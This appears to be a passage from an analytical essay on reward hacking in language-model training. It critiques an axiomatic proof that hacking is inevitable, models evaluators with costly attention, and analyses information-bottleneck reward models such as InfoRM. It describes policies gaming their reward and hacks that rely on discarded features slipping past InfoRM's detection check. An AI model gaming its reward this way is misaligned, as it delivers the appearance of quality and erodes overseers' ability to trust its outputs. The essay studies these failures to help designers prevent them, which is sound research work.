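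But the axiom does not imply that any dimension has zero weight in the evaluation. A single score equal to the sum of both qualities satisfies the axiom because it reports one dimension instead of two. An agent that maximizes this score divides its effort equally between the qualities, with no loss. In reply to a similar objection, Wang and Huang say that a single score lets the agent improve in only one direction. That is not a problem if the designer wants that direction. The number of dimensions does not measure how closely the score follows the designer's goal, which is what matters.

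The third axiom is that the agent's behavior responds to the evaluation. Training would be pointless otherwise, but the proof relies on a much stronger condition, that the agent allocates its effort optimally. Egashira and colleagues' models dropped the phrase "let me verify" even though using it would have earned the full reward every time.

The fourth assumption is that effort is limited. The proof also assumes that effort on one dimension does not improve the others. Wang and Huang acknowledge that careful reasoning might improve both accuracy and coherence, but say this would weaken the distortion without removing it. The limit on effort is less clear for a policy that does most of the work of learning a skill in training and can then use it without further effort.

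The fifth axiom concerns agents with many tools. Each pair of tools may interact, so the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly, the share of dimensions it covers falls toward zero. The axiom doesn't support the further claim that hacking then grows without limit, because the uncovered interactions might matter little and one test of the final result can cover many interactions at once. The proof cites an earlier result as showing that distortion rises as coverage falls, but that result shows only that some distortion exists.

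Wang and Huang also propose an index for predicting distortions before deployment: the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the designer's. They state that an agent overinvests in any measured dimension whose index is above 1. This is false when another dimension has a much higher index. With square-root production, three equally valuable dimensions and indexes of 1.2, 3 and 0.5, the first dimension gets 13% of the effort, well below the ideal share of one third. The index could still help a designer spot the most overrewarded dimension, but the paper reports no experiments with it.

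The word "equilibrium" is also too strong, because the designer in the model never chooses anything. If the designer lowered every rᵢ toward zero, the agent's weights would approach the right proportions. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage again, and it works here only because the agent, by assumption, shares some of the designer's goals. The argument still supports the narrower conclusion that an agent with limited effort neglects valuable qualities that its reward leaves out.

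### Designers with limited attention

Designers leave things out of rewards partly because checking them takes effort. Mu and colleagues, whose simulated manager paid for each kind of information, also studied a simpler case with one worker. As information about output became more costly, the manager tied the worker's pay less closely to output, and profit fell. The effect was stronger when the worker chose effort more randomly, because careful payment then influenced the worker less.

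A designer in the manager's position would not look closely at responses and would give similar rewards to good and bad ones. In the two-feature model this lowers rJ, so the designer's information cost adds to the policy's, and the policy has less reason to pay close attention.

The problem can grow as the policy improves. Suppose an evaluator has stakes of 1 and an information cost of 0.4, and knows what share of responses are correct. By the earlier threshold, she accepts every response without reading it once that share exceeds 92%. Her verdicts then carry no information, J is zero, and a policy that bears its own information cost has no incentive to stay accurate. This conclusion is derived from the model, and a policy that has already learned to do the work might keep doing it.

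A designer could avoid this by fixing an audit rate in advance and keeping to it even when audits seem unnecessary. Mu and colleagues' longer simulation, with four workers, shows why this can help. When observing effort was costly, the workers tried to appear more able than they were, which raised profit. But within any single run the manager gained from observing effort, so it would have had to give up that gain to get the larger one.

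Their manager also focused most on output at the start, and more so in longer runs. That early information stayed useful because the workers' abilities did not change. But a policy changes during training, so an audit at the start gives little information about hacks that appear later, as the lists did in Helff and colleagues' experiment.

### Reward models that discard information

Some developers limit information on purpose. *InfoRM* (2024) introduced a reward model that compresses each response into a short internal description and scores only that description. The hope is that details irrelevant to people's preferences, such as length, will not survive. The method builds on the *information bottleneck*, a technique that weighs how well a description predicts something against how much information it contains. A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025),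 writes the objective as

fit to human preferences − β × information kept

This has the same form as Sims's objective, with β as the penalty per nat of information. The penalty is the same for every nat, so the bottleneck does not distinguish intended features from proxies. It keeps the features that best predict the raters' choices relative to the information they require.

A simplified calculation shows how that could go wrong. Suppose a feature has two equally likely values and matches the raters' choices with probability a. An ideal bottleneck applied to that feature alone keeps any information about it only if β is below (2a − 1)².

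| Feature | Match with raters' choices | Dropped when β exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Weak proxy | 60% | 0.04 |
| Correctness | 75% | 0.25 |
| Strong proxy | 85% | 0.49 |

At β = 0.1, the bottleneck removes the weak proxy and keeps correctness, as its designers intend, but at β = 0.3 it removes correctness and keeps the strong proxy. It is most likely to remove correctness when raters find it hard to check, because their choices then follow it less closely. The network may also have trouble extracting correctness, which would leave little information about it to keep at any β.

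*InfoRM* also looks for responses with unusual compressed descriptions to detect when a policy is exploiting the reward model. That check could miss a hack that relies on a discarded feature, since a wrong but well-formatted response may have the same description as a correct one. To find out what a bottleneck removed, a designer would need pairs of responses in which the proxy and the intended feature disagree, such as *BiasReducer*'s pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer.
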